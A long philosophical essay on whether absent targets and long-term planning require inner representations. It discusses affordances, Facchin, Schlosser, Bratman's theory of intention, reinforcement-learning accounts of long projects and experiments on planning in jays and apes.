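In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) try to explain how people might deal with absent things without representing them. They use the psychologist James Gibson's notion of an *affordance*, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer. A chair affords sitting, but what a thing affords also depends on the abilities and customs of the people who use it, so a chair can also be firewood or part of a party game. Kiverstein and Rietveld speak of a "landscape" of affordances because small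 possibilities are nested inside larger ones. Someone who silences their phone on entering a library is getting ready both to open the next door and to read quietly for a long time.

Kiverstein and Rietveld's example of an absent target is the 17.30 train home. The train will leave from the other side of town, but an office worker can check their watch, leave the office at a certain time, lock the door and take the usual route to the station. Each step responds to something at hand and prepares for the next, and the worker adjusts if something unexpected happens. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that the worker deals with the absent train without any reasoning that is detached from the surroundings.

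This describes a routine well and shows how much the surroundings contribute. But suppose that today the worker has to catch the 16.10 to a funeral in another town. The watch, the door and the route to the station are the same as usual. Unless there's a note on the desk, the worker leaves early because something about the worker is different today. Kiverstein and Rietveld would call this a different state of readiness for action, but that leaves open whether the state stands in for the earlier train.

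Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss a harder case from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who imagines returning to the New Jersey house where he grew up in the 1970s. He describes its layout and the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall, which he may not have thought about for decades. Like Degenaar and Myin, they say he re-enacts earlier perceptions. On their account, he pretends to be ready for the actions the house would make possible, without carrying them out. An opponent will say he needs an inner model of the house to guide the pretence. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that a model carries information because it varies systematically with what it models, and that we can find this kind of variation between a person's patterns of readiness and the affordances around them, without looking for a model inside the head.

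But the poster is long gone, and the patterns of readiness belong to Shapiro. If one pattern goes with the bathroom and another with the bedroom, and he can run through them decades later, the patterns look a lot like the family of stand-ins in Haugeland's definition. Kiverstein and Rietveld define representations as stand-ins that can be right or wrong, and give the example of misremembering the colour of a wall. They also allow that a re-enactment may fail to resemble the original experience if the person misremembers. Perhaps they can explain how a re-enactment can fail without being an inaccurate stand-in. If they can't, they have described how Shapiro represents his old house. They acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and offer only brief sketches of creative imagination and abstract thought.

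### Information in the surroundings

In a March 2026 preprint, Facchin argues that the challenge never properly arises, rather than trying to explain how anyone deals with absent things. Even if a target sends an agent no usable signal, something else in the agent's surroundings may carry information about the target. To conclude that dealing with absent targets requires representations, Clark and Toribio must therefore assume that when a target is absent or abstract, and so does not directly provide the information an agent needs, the environment generally does not provide it either. Facchin calls this assumption the *informational unavailability presupposition*.

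He thinks this is false, and his first example is a traveller. Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport, far outside Milan, and wants to see the city's cathedral. No signal from the cathedral reaches her at the airport, and she has no mental map of Milan because she has never been there. She still finds her way by following signs to the train, reading the map in the metro station, checking her phone or asking people.

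People often arrange their surroundings to make such tasks easier. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order customers asked for the drinks, so they don't have to remember it. Sudoku players write the possible numbers in each cell. A cook who keeps washed mushrooms apart from unwashed ones can see at a glance which are which. These are all *external stores*, meaning marks, objects or texts in the surroundings that carry information an agent would otherwise have to remember.

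Other organisms also get information about absent things from their surroundings. Many wasp species chemically mark places they have visited and respond to the marks when they return. Some bacteria and yeasts prepare for harmful conditions when they detect a cue that tends to precede those conditions. This cue is a natural sign rather than a store of information. Some robots solve certain mazes without memory by using their position relative to the walls.

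The wasps are probably Facchin's best example. The earlier visit is absent, but a present mark carries information about it, so the wasp needs no inner trace of the visit. A purely responsive agent could do the same. But the mark helps only when the wasp is close enough to detect it. If a wasp on the far side of a field flew straight to the one patch it had not yet searched, we would need another explanation.

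His jumping spiders are a less clear case. They look over the possible routes to their prey and pick one that leads there, so they get the information from their surroundings. But some routes first take the spider away from its prey, and something has to keep it from turning back once it has set off.

For abstract targets, Facchin's main example is a neural network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of an echo distinguishes the two. Facchin points out that when philosophers look for representations in a network, they look at patterns of activity in its hidden layers, and this network had no hidden layer. Such a network computes something of the form

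$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

where the numbers $x_i$ describe the echo, the weights $w_i$ come from training, and $f$ turns the total into a verdict. The network was still highly accurate, so the echo itself must carry enough information for the task. One could say that the weights represent mines and rocks. Facchin replies that the weights stay fixed while the network is running, so they cannot track what the sonar is pointing at. Each weight also contributes to the verdict on every object, so the weights do not match up with objects in the way that places on a map match up with places in a city.

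This is good evidence that a target can be abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense without requiring inner representations. Hidden layers might still help with the task. Gorman and Sejnowski also trained networks that had them, and one of their two papers from that year is an analysis of the hidden units. But the example is not evidence about absent targets, because the mine or rock is returning an echo while the network classifies it, and the formula has no term for earlier echoes.

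### Reading signs and choosing between them

A natural objection is that signs help only people who can read them, and that Benedetta also has to choose the signs to the metro over the ones to the toilets. Both reading and choosing might well require inner representations. Facchin answers that he never denied this. He needs to show only that the information is available, and he thinks public signs clearly provide it, since it is hard to see what else they could be for.

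He adds that selecting information does not always require representations. A female cricket finds a male by his song, and she doesn't have to pick it out from other sounds, because the shape of her body makes her deaf to them.

A fixed filter works for the cricket because she is always listening for the same thing. But the signs at Malpensa look the same to Benedetta as to someone visiting an aunt in the suburbs. They show how to reach many places, but not which one she wants to reach. That has to come from her, or perhaps from a note in her pocket that she has to remember to look at. The example therefore supports a more limited conclusion than it first seems to, because a traveller can leave the route to her surroundings but usually has to keep track of the destination herself.

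Clark and Toribio also probably don't need the presupposition in the form that Facchin attacks. He shows that surroundings *often* carry information about absent things, but Clark and Toribio were arguing against people who hold that no cognition involves representations. To show that this view is premature, they only need some tasks that people can do without getting the information from the target or their surroundings, and that nobody has explained without representations. Shapiro picturing his old bedroom seems to be one.

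Facchin sets dreaming aside as exceptional. He also says that someone recalling an event without any external trigger would not refute him, because he does not claim that the environment always provides enough information. This protects his claim about what is typical. But Clark and Toribio can rest their challenge on exactly these cases, and anti-representationalists have to explain them however rare they are. (Unprompted memories do not seem all that rare.)

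Facchin could appeal to the burden of proof. Psychologists who study animals usually follow Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining behaviour by a sophisticated mental process when a simpler one would do. He applies this rule to the macaques. Closely allied monkeys tend to stay near each other, and dominant monkeys often show their rank so clearly that even untrained people can recognise it. A macaque might therefore associate a lower-ranking monkey with the dominant one often seen beside it, and leave both alone.

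This is plausible, and it would mean that the macaque needs no representation of the hierarchy. But the macaque still has to keep the association when it meets the lower-ranking monkey alone, so the explanation still requires memory. Morgan's canon also gives no evidence that representations are absent, and Facchin says he has not shown that they are.

### Whether anti-representationalists have already met the challenge

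Facchin's second argument grants the presupposition. He says representationalists still have to admit that their opponents have already met the challenge, because of what representationalists believe about seeing and moving. A round image on the retina could come from a ball of radius $r$ at distance $d$, or from any ball of radius $kr$ at distance $kd$. Representationalists usually conclude that the signals we get from visible objects do not settle what the objects are, which makes the objects abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense. They also usually hold that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to control the movement, which makes the moving body absent in Clark and Toribio's sense.

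It follows that even reaching for a cup is representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio conceded that researchers such as Brooks and Beer had explained some coordination between sensing and moving without appealing to representations. So, by representationalists' own standards, anti-representationalists have already explained some representation-hungry behaviour.

The argument challenges anyone who holds both that all such coordination is representation-hungry and that simple robots achieve it without representations. But a representationalist could stop conceding that the robots lack representations, or could say that the robots never faced the problem. A robot that turns away whenever a sensor reading gets high is not working out the size of anything, so it doesn't need to distinguish a large, distant ball from a small, near one that can produce the same image.

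Even if the robots solved some representation-hungry problems, the same methods may not solve the rest. Making up for a delay of a fraction of a second is very different from remembering a house after forty years. Facchin replies that Clark and Toribio defined the category by absence and abstractness, so representationalists can't now say they only meant sophisticated thought. He is right that the category covers very different tasks, but this also makes it harder to argue from success with some of them to success with the others.

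### What an agent has to carry with it

Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, thinks the question of whether cognition requires representations is probably spurious, and that trying to settle it has no practical or theoretical use. Some of this dispute supports his view. Kiverstein and Rietveld could call Shapiro's patterns of readiness representations without changing anything else they say about them, and it's not obvious that anyone's predictions would change.

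However, the disagreement is not only about the word "representation". Facchin accepts that cognition depends at least partly on what goes on inside the agent. If an agent uses information it picked up earlier, and neither the target nor the surroundings supply that information now, then the agent must have kept it, whatever we call the state that carries it. Such states differ in how many uses the agent can make of them. The woman in the hallway has a state that makes her walk in a curve in one particular place. Shapiro can use his to describe his bedroom, and he could presumably also draw a plan of it or work out whether a piano would have fitted under the poster. The more uses an agent can make of such a state, including uses it has never practised, the less the state looks like a habit and the more reason we have to say that it stands in for something.

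In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, the philosopher Markus Schlosser argues that planning is a further kind of representation-hungry phenomenon, one that can't be reduced to the absent and the abstract. Benedetta's journey suggests why. Even with a sign to the cathedral at every corner, she would still have to keep intending to get there.

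## Whether long-term purposes require represented plans

On the plane, Benedetta might form the intention to see the cathedral, but that intention has to affect what she does hours later, when she is tired and the train turns out not to be running. Merely thinking about the cathedral doesn't have to affect what she does later, because the thought is over as soon as she turns to something else. Schlosser points out that even if deliberating about the future consisted entirely of thinking about absent things, people would still have to carry out their decisions later.

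Picturing a goal and pursuing it can each happen without the other. At dusk, the creature in the termite example might picture tomorrow's mound, then leave without its stick at dawn. Someone who gets up at four to catch a plane can pack, lock the door and call a taxi without thinking about why they are travelling.

Something has to connect a decision with later behaviour because, as Ferrero (2022) points out in *Agency and time*, people can act only in the present. To bring about something in the distant future, they have to rely on the effects of what they do now or on doing more later.

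### Bratman's theory of intention

Many philosophers once followed Donald Davidson in explaining intentional action by beliefs and desires alone. In one of his examples, a cook adds spice to a stew because they want to improve the taste and believe spice will do so. A plan for next spring is harder to explain this way. Some desires fade within an afternoon, and others persist even when the person has good reason not to act on them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a kind of state separate from beliefs and desires.

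On his theory, an intention settles what to do. Someone can spend years wanting both to visit the coast and to keep the money, but deciding to go ends the deliberation. The intention is also stable, meaning the person doesn't reopen the question without a good reason. It guides further planning too, because most plans start out incomplete and the person has to fill in the means later. *Beyond Deliberation*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that a standing intention works as a filter, so the person tends to drop conflicting options before evaluating them.

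Bratman thinks that intentions also come with rational requirements. The review of *Rational and Social Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises them: a person must not intend an end without intending the means they believe necessary, or have intentions they believe are inconsistent. The requirements also limit when a person may abandon an intention. So someone who intends to go away in April has to arrange a way to travel, and should not also agree to work every day that month.

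People need such states partly because deliberation takes time and effort. Bratman imagines "frictionless deliberators", who can work out the best course of action instantly and without effort. They could start from scratch at every moment, whereas people have to rely on earlier conclusions. But saving effort is only one of six roles that Ferrero lists for intentions and plans, and he notes that these roles may be partly independent. The creature with the stick, for example, needs a state that guides its behaviour in the morning, but not necessarily one that ends deliberation, since it may never have deliberated.

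Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, thinks intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, and that actions should have the main one. But his claim is about what makes people rational, so one could accept it and still believe that people have inner states that preserve their decisions over time.

### Schlosser's argument

Schlosser grants, for the sake of argument, that anti-representationalists can explain thought about absent and abstract things, but argues that they still can't explain planning. His main example is someone who decides to go on holiday sometime in April, to some place with beautiful beaches. They may never have planned a holiday before. Over the following weeks they choose a place, dates and a means of transport.

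An inner representation of the plan would explain how the decision lasts and how the details come to fit it. Schlosser argues that none of the five alternatives he finds in the anti-representationalist literature works. He calls this an inference to the best explanation, in which the best explanation is also the only plausible one. He doesn't claim to have proved that an explanation without representations is impossible, so a sixth alternative could overturn his conclusion. He also says that he is not committed to a language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. If he is right, planners need inner representations, though not necessarily ones that resemble words.

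The first alternative to represented plans is affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers. An advertisement for cheap flights offers the same possibility to everyone who can afford a ticket, but only some of them want a beach holiday in April. Schlosser argues that plans guide people through changing and sometimes unpredictable circumstances, so what people do cannot depend only on their circumstances.

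The second is re-enactment. If imagining is a partial replay of seeing, perhaps people carry out plans by replaying their earlier deliberation. Schlosser finds this hopeless, because the person catching an early plane doesn't have to go over their reasons at every step. A defender could reply that people replay only a fragment, such as a picture of the beach. But people also picture beaches when they daydream, so the defender would have to explain why the picture leads to a booking in one case and not the other.

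The third alternative, dispositions and habits, is the most promising. Habits can't explain a first holiday, because even if every step is habitual, from calling the taxi to boarding the plane, the person has never combined them in this way. But people can acquire some dispositions instantly, and perhaps making a decision just is acquiring one. Schlosser accepts that this might work for simple if-then plans, such as deciding to invite a friend to dinner if you see her at work. He thinks it fails for the April holiday because the plan doesn't yet specify any particular action that the person could be disposed to perform.

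A defender could reply that the person acquires dispositions to *plan*. They become inclined to read travel pages, ask about leave and compare prices, all without having chosen a flight. But the list of dispositions has no obvious end. The same decision might lead them to turn down a job that starts in April, renew a passport or take swimming lessons. All of these make sense for someone who is going to the sea in April. If one state can lead to the holiday through all these different behaviours, it passes Ward's test for a representation that shapes action. So Schlosser's conclusion seems to hold, although his argument needs this extra step.

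The fourth alternative is that people first learn to plan aloud with others and later do it silently, much as children count on their fingers before they count in their heads. Schlosser objects that joining in shared activities already requires the ability to form and pursue intentions. This isn't decisive, because a child might need only very brief intentions to join in, and might learn from doing so how to make plans for next month. His second objection is stronger: once the skill is internal, it has to consist of some state of the person. If that state is a representation, anti-representationalism fails, and if it is a disposition, the earlier problems with dispositions apply again.

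The last alternative is dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to describe how an agent and its surroundings change together. Such systems often have *attractors*, regions that the system moves towards once it gets close, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. An intention might be an attractor. But if the attractor belongs to the agent and its surroundings together, it is unlikely to last when the surroundings change from a kitchen in January to an airport in April. If it belongs to the agent alone, it must stay in place for months and have parts for the different sub-goals, and Schlosser thinks that would make it a representation in a strong sense.

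Schlosser assumes here, as he does about internalised skills, that any such inner state is either a representation or a disposition. An opponent who denies this would have to describe a third kind of state that can play the same role.

Schlosser also uses planning to argue against a more moderate view, that planning requires representations but skilled activities such as typing do not. People often type to carry out a plan, for example when filling in a booking form, so explaining their typing means mentioning a representation. A moderate could answer that the plan explains why the person is typing, but that no representation is needed to explain how they hit the right keys. Schlosser would reject such a clean division, because he thinks plans often guide and adjust skilled activity while it is going on.

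### Intentions that change what stands out

Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin, in *Distal Engagement*, want to explain long-term goals without representations, but they agree that affordances are not enough. They argue that a watch and a familiar route guide an office worker to the station for the 17.30 train only because the worker already intends to be home for dinner. Even Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues, who use the same example to defend affordances, remark that "there is no light bouncing off the future".

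Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin borrow three kinds of intention from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. A *distal* intention is directed at a later goal, such as buying a house in five years. A *present* intention guides what someone is doing now, and a *motor* intention controls details such as the grip on a glass. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin think earlier accounts explain how one present intention leads to the next, but not how a distal intention organises the series.

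Their answer starts from the idea that perceiving is an active search. A pen can be used to write, stir coffee or mark a page. Someone who wants a bookmark looks for a suitable length and shape, and so notices that the pen would do. The intention makes this existing possibility stand out. Similarly, someone who has decided to save for a house may find an invitation to a new restaurant less appealing than before.

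Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin argue that distal intentions depend on talking to oneself. People learn in conversation to manage tensions with others, and then use the same skill on themselves. For example, someone enjoying lunch with a friend reminds themselves of an appointment and leaves. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin think the intention is itself part of this self-regulation over time, and they deny that a mental representation underlies such reminders.

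This leaves the gaps between reminders unexplained. A person saving for a house will spend most of those five years not reminding themselves of it. When the restaurant invitation arrives, it either prompts a reminder or already looks less appealing without one. In both cases, the earlier decision must have left something in the person that lasted through the gap. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin could call this a changed pattern of attention. But that pattern would have to affect how the person responds to restaurants, used cars and job offers in other cities, the same open-ended variety that was a problem for dispositions.

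Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin's idea about attention doesn't depend on the rest of their account. A representationalist can agree that intentions often work by changing what people notice, which would explain why keeping to a plan does not always feel like a struggle. Their claim about self-directed speech is easier to challenge, because they themselves mention evidence that apes and birds of the crow family make long-term plans. If that evidence holds up, talking to oneself is not the only way to form a distal intention.

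### Whether a long project is a series of immediate choices

A different challenge to Bratman accepts inner representations but doubts that people need represented *plans*. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward which actions to take. A *reward function* specifies how much each outcome matters to the agent. The *value* of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now, usually with later rewards counting for less:

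$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ is the action, $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the simplest case, the agent chooses the action with the highest value in each situation.

The philosopher Chandra Sripada argued in 2025 that human agents work in broadly this way, a view he calls valuationism. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition* (2026), he describes a single scale for comparing very different options, which shows how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. In his slides for a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he presents deliberation, planning and self-control as capacities that arise from reward and value,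 and argues that an agent cannot change its basic reward function by learning. This would help explain why people pursue the same things for years.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, another 2026 conference paper, calls this the *proximal* conception of long projects. Every decision is about what to do next, and a project stays coherent because the pattern of rewards stays much the same. On Bratman's *distal* conception, a person can decide now what to do in the future, and the resulting intention can keep them committed to it even when other options look better.

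A proximal agent has to remember facts about the world and how good various outcomes are. A distal agent also has to remember what it has decided to do. So a proximal agent could pursue a distant goal for years without storing a plan. Its representations wouldn't have to resemble words, either. In slides on motivation, de Font Reaulx says the value representations that valuationists posit are simple and non-conceptual.

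*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to planning, which it defines as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. The evidence comes from two-stage tasks. The first choice makes some second-stage options more likely than others, and each of those options has its own chance of reward. If the experimenter changes the link between the stages or the value of a later option, people tend to change their first choice, which suggests that they are looking ahead.

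The paper argues that this undermines two of Bratman's claims. If planning is a kind of deliberation, people do not form an intention, stop deliberating and then begin to plan. And if a simulation includes the steps that lead to an outcome, people choose ends and means together. The second point is partly right, since few people would settle on a beach holiday without some idea of whether they could afford to get there. But someone can decide in January to go in April and leave the choice between train and plane until March. The experiments show that people look ahead when they choose, but not what happens to the choice over the following two months, which Bratman's theory is meant to explain.

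Reinforcement learning also has something that looks a little like an intention. The paper mentions *options*, which bundle many small actions into one choice, such as getting a drink. Each option has its own policy and stopping condition, and an agent that chooses one normally follows it until it meets that condition. Some agents can abandon an option early if a better one appears. An agent that needed a strong reason to do so would be close to the kind of agent Bratman describes.

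### Putting off an unpleasant task

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* tests the proximal conception with an everyday case. Someone has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day, but the longer they wait, the greater the risk that something will stop them from doing it. Psychologists have found that people can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

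One simple way to see the difficulty is to suppose that a cost $c$ weighs fully today but only $dc$ if it comes later, where $d$ is less than 1. If waiting another day adds a probability $p$ of failure, and failure would cost $L$, then waiting looks better whenever

$$(1-d)\,c > pL.$$

On Sunday, the whole week is still ahead, so the person prefers to do the task on Monday, when the risk is lowest. On Monday, the task seems more burdensome, and waiting seems better as long as $p$ is small. A person who decides again each morning will therefore put the task off until the risk has grown.

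The paper considers three ways in which reinforcement learning might explain acting early and rejects them all. One is that if people act early, the task must not have been burdensome for them. This would make the theory compatible with any behaviour, and therefore uninformative.

A better suggestion is that people work out that delay will leave them worse off in the long run and adopt a policy for controlling their own choices. But the policy protects them only if they stick to it on Monday morning despite their reluctance, rather than reassessing it, and then it does what Bratman says an intention does.

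The third suggestion is that people simulate acting early and learn to treat the steps as a single unit. That might explain why the task goes smoothly once they have begun, but it seems less able to explain why they begin on Monday.

So the case counts against an agent that consults only its current values. It counts less clearly against reinforcement learning in general, because a theorist could add a memory of earlier decisions and a penalty for overriding them, which would produce a distal account stated in terms of reward.

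### Why a past decision should count

Even Bratman's planners have to act in the present, so the claim that long projects consist of present actions is trivial. In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (2022), Ferrero asks what more it takes for someone to act as a single agent over time.

Ferrero begins with much simpler agents, such as a pigeon pecking at seeds. It cares only about the seeds nearby, but its pecking can add up to an hour of foraging that keeps it alive overnight. He calls such creatures *simple continuous agents* and conjectures that most or all non-human organisms are like this. He also imagines agents that exist only for a moment but understand the distant effects of what they do. They could start a plan but not guide it, and would have to hope that later agents carried it on. People both last through their projects and understand them as wholes. Ferrero compares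 piling up stones, which someone can do by adding one stone after another, with building a house, where each step has to fit an overall structure.

But understanding the structure doesn't guarantee that a person will keep going, because they can reject an earlier plan at any moment. Ferrero argues that they aren't obliged to keep to a plan just because it is theirs. A person can change their outlook completely and still be the same continuous person. They can have a stronger kind of unity if they try to hold the parts of their life together, but that unity lasts only as long as they keep accepting the shared outlook, so it can't oblige them to accept it. He compares a plan to an invitation to one's future self.

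Ferrero illustrates this with agents who live one day at a time in a stable environment. He thinks that if someone suddenly asked one of these agents to save for a retirement decades away, the agent could reasonably treat that distant self as a separate person with whom it might cooperate. It could still save, but saving would be more like helping a relative than carrying out its own long-term plan.

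On Bratman's account, people therefore have to go along with their earlier decision each time they act on it, though they normally do so without noticing. The proximal and distal conceptions differ on whether the earlier decision makes a difference of its own, beyond the facts and values that the person now has in mind.

### A year of saving

Suppose a woman joins a travel club in January. If she pays £100 a month for twelve months, she gets a holiday the following January, but if she misses a payment, the club cancels the booking and keeps the money. Each month she could spend the £100 on a dinner out instead. Say a dinner is worth 1 unit to her, the holiday is worth 20, and she values each reward 5% less for every month she has to wait.

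In the first month the holiday is worth $20 \times 0.95^{12}$, or about 10.8, while twelve monthly dinners are worth about 9.2, so she pays. By June the holiday is worth about 14.0 and the remaining dinners 6.0, so she pays again, and the choice keeps getting easier. She doesn't need to remember deciding anything, because a statement showing her payments so far would be enough. On the proximal conception, long projects normally work this way, and in this case the process works well.

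Suppose that on an evening in June a friend invites her to a concert that would cost her the £100. At any other time she would rate the concert at 3 units, but that evening she rates it at 10. The concert and the dinners she could have in the following months are then worth about 15 units together, which is more than the holiday. An agent that acts on its present values will therefore go to the concert and regret it the next day.

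A distal agent has two ways to resist. According to *Agency and time*, the philosopher Richard Holton thinks resolutions are meant to stop people from reconsidering, so she might pay without considering the concert at all. On Bratman's view, she might reconsider, notice that her enthusiasm is temporary and keep to the plan anyway. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou asks why the woman in June should defer to her January self, if being rational just means serving the values one has. That is a serious question about whether she *ought* to resist, but people can resist whatever the answer is.

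A valuationist could say that she resists because she expects to feel regret. If she would regret only losing the holiday, the calculation already includes that loss. But if she would also regret breaking her resolution, she has to remember making it, so the explanation still depends on her earlier decision.

An experiment could test the two conceptions against each other by giving two groups of people the same balance, information and temptation in June. The experimenter would make the first five payments for everyone, so that nobody had given up any dinners, and would randomly choose one group to decide in January what to do in June. If the groups resist equally often, current facts and values probably explain their resistance. If the group that decided in advance resists more often, the decision itself seems to matter. The experimenter would also have to check that deciding had not simply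 made the holiday more attractive to that group.

Mistakes would be informative too. Suppose a course comes up in June that the woman would prefer to the holiday if she considered it. An agent that compares all its options by value should choose the course, but one that filters out whatever conflicts with its plan may never consider it. *Beyond Deliberation* notes that a filter based only on value could not exclude such an option, because the agent would value it highly.

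Other changes would test the remaining accounts. If her bank closed and she set up the payments elsewhere, a habit of pressing the same buttons each payday could not explain why she kept saving. On Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin's account, the concert should look less inviting to her from the start, and she should save less if she is prevented from talking to herself.

*Beyond Deliberation* also predicts that intentions can change without deliberation, which none of these accounts emphasises. People have to store intentions in memory, so the processes that alter memories can alter intentions too. Replaying past experiences may change how valuable the holiday seems, feelings may attach to it, and its details may fade. If the woman began saving for a particular island and now remembers only "somewhere warm by the sea", a cheaper trip that she would have ruled out in January becomes acceptable.

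The paper proposes that people reconsider only when such changes become large enough to be worth the effort. In this hybrid, intentions filter options over long periods, and values shift between reconsiderations. This would also make the experiment harder to interpret, because someone who gives up in June may have been losing interest since March without knowing it.

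## Experiments on animals that prepare for the future

A jay that hides peanuts in the evening may be providing for the morning, or it may just be hiding spare food as jays normally do. Unlike a woman saving for a holiday, it can't say what it is saving for, so researchers have to judge from its behaviour. If it is providing for the morning, creatures without words are less tied to the present than Condillac and Langer thought.

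### Present and future needs

Much of this research responds to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, the claim that animals, unlike humans, cannot anticipate and prepare for a future event involving a need they don't currently feel (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis defended the hypothesis in 1997.

The hypothesis allows for what Osvath and Gärdenfors call immediate planning, such as when a hungry chimpanzee goes to find a twig for termite fishing. But it implies that no chimpanzee that has just eaten its fill of termites would save a twig for tomorrow.

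Researchers use this strict standard because an animal that already wants the reward might prepare for that reason alone. But an animal that fails to meet the standard may still be able to represent the future. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) note in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* that imagining feeling different from how one feels now may be a different ability from imagining a future action. A hungry chimpanzee might picture tomorrow's mound in detail and still be unable to imagine being full.

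The memory researcher Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian tale, which Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024) retell in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*. A girl dreams of a pudding that she can't eat because she has no spoon. The next night she puts a spoon under her pillow in case the dream comes back. To pass the *spoon test*, an animal must get a tool in one place for use in another, without a current need or cue prompting it. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, explain that Tulving wanted the need to arise in a different place or context so that the animal would have to apply past knowledge to a new setting.

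### Breakfast for jays

In 2007, Caroline Raby and her colleagues at Cambridge gave eight scrub-jays a reason to hide food in one room rather than another. Each bird had access to one of two rooms each morning, alternating between them. For the first two hours, it always found food in one room and never in the other. It could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both rooms for the first time. They hid about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

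A second experiment suggests that the jays didn't hide food in that room just because they had been hungry there. This time they got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other, and they then hid more kibble in the peanut room and more peanuts in the kibble room. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) reports that Nicola Clayton, who worked on the study, concluded that jays have a sophisticated concept of past, present and future.

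The best feature of these experiments is that each bird got only one chance to hide food, so it could not have learned from digging up earlier stores that one choice was better than the other. In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) accept that this rules out such learning, but they discuss the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's alternative explanation that jays may simply tend to hide each food in places where they haven't found that food before.

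Spreading each food across several hiding places would be useful, because a thief that raided one place would get only part of the bird's supply of any one food. There is also some support from the wild, where American crows feeding at walnut trees carry nuts up to two kilometres away before hiding them. Observers never saw them hide any near the trees.

Amodio and colleagues describe how this might work. Suppose a jay gives three places equal weights as hiding places for peanuts. If it then finds peanuts in place A, the weight of A falls:

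$$w_A < w_B = w_C$$

The jay now hides most of its peanuts in B and C. It must remember where it found peanuts, but it doesn't need to expect anything about tomorrow. This *compensatory caching* would produce both of Raby's results.

Other experiments put the birds' present and future wants in conflict. An animal that has eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in that food but not in others. In 2007, Sérgio Correia and his colleagues fed scrub-jays one of two foods before letting them hide both, and the other before letting them dig up what they had hidden. The jays preferred to hide the food they had just filled up on, which was the one they would want later. Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported a similar result with Eurasian jays in 2012.

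Compensatory caching doesn't obviously explain this, but learning might, because these birds went through the procedure more than once. When a jay first dug up its stores, it may have remembered hiding the food it now enjoyed, and so come to value hiding that food in that place. It could then have repeated the action in later sessions without imagining what it would want. Amodio and colleagues call this *mnemonic association*, and it requires a good memory for events.

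Amodio and colleagues show that the two explanations together cover all the jay experiments, though neither does alone. Planning has the advantage of being a single explanation, but this advantage seems modest, since a bird could easily have both an inherited way of spreading its stores and an ability to learn from what it digs up.

### When past and future point to different rooms

In Raby's experiments, the room that had been empty in the past was also the room that the bird should expect to be empty tomorrow. Amodio and colleagues designed a test that separates the two. Over nine mornings, Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, while food appeared every other morning. A bird that started in room A with food had this experience:

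| Room | The bird's three mornings there | Its next morning there, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | food, none, food | none |
| B | none, food, none | food |
| C | food, none, food | none |

A bird that plans should hide food in A, where it will be tomorrow, and perhaps in C, while one that compensates for past shortages should hide it in B.

The jays showed neither compensatory caching nor planning. Six birds were tested, and one, Caracas, hid 7, 8 and 7 items in the three rooms. The researchers compared several statistical models by their posterior probability, which is how probable each model is given the data and the starting assumptions. The model in which jays ignore the differences between rooms had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. In an earlier version with two kinds of food, also with six birds, the best model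 was again one in which the jays ignored the differences between rooms.

This result is weaker evidence against planning than the figure of 0.002 suggests. The jays had to keep track of a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once, and a wild jay is unlikely to meet food that follows such a pattern. They spent only 15 minutes in a room each morning, compared with two hours in Raby's study, and each bird had one test trial. A jay that can plan for a regular breakfast might well fail this test. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that their results rule out very large effects of either planning or compensation in their design.

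Still, Boyle and Brown (2024) report in *Why might animals remember?* that similar studies with Canada jays and Eurasian jays did not find the scrub-jays' pattern. They think differences in species or method might explain this, though the failures may also raise doubts about how to interpret the scrub-jay results. Amodio and colleagues call for repeating Raby's experiments with scrub-jays, which seems the obvious thing to do when so much depends on results from eight birds.

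### Saving and making tools

Jays hide food naturally, so even a well-planned store may reflect an ability that works only for food. Experiments with tools avoid this problem. The bonobos and orangutans that kept a suitable tool for up to 14 hours come fairly close to passing the spoon test, because they carried the tool away and brought it back when they could use it.

Critics reply that the apes may have learned to value the tool itself because it had got them food, much as people value banknotes, and carried it off with no thought of a later task. Kunčická and colleagues describe the evidence for planning in apes and birds of the crow family as convincing, but add that the tasks needed extensive training, which makes it hard to exclude associative learning. These two judgements seem hard to reconcile, because behaviour that training could have produced is not convincing evidence of planning.

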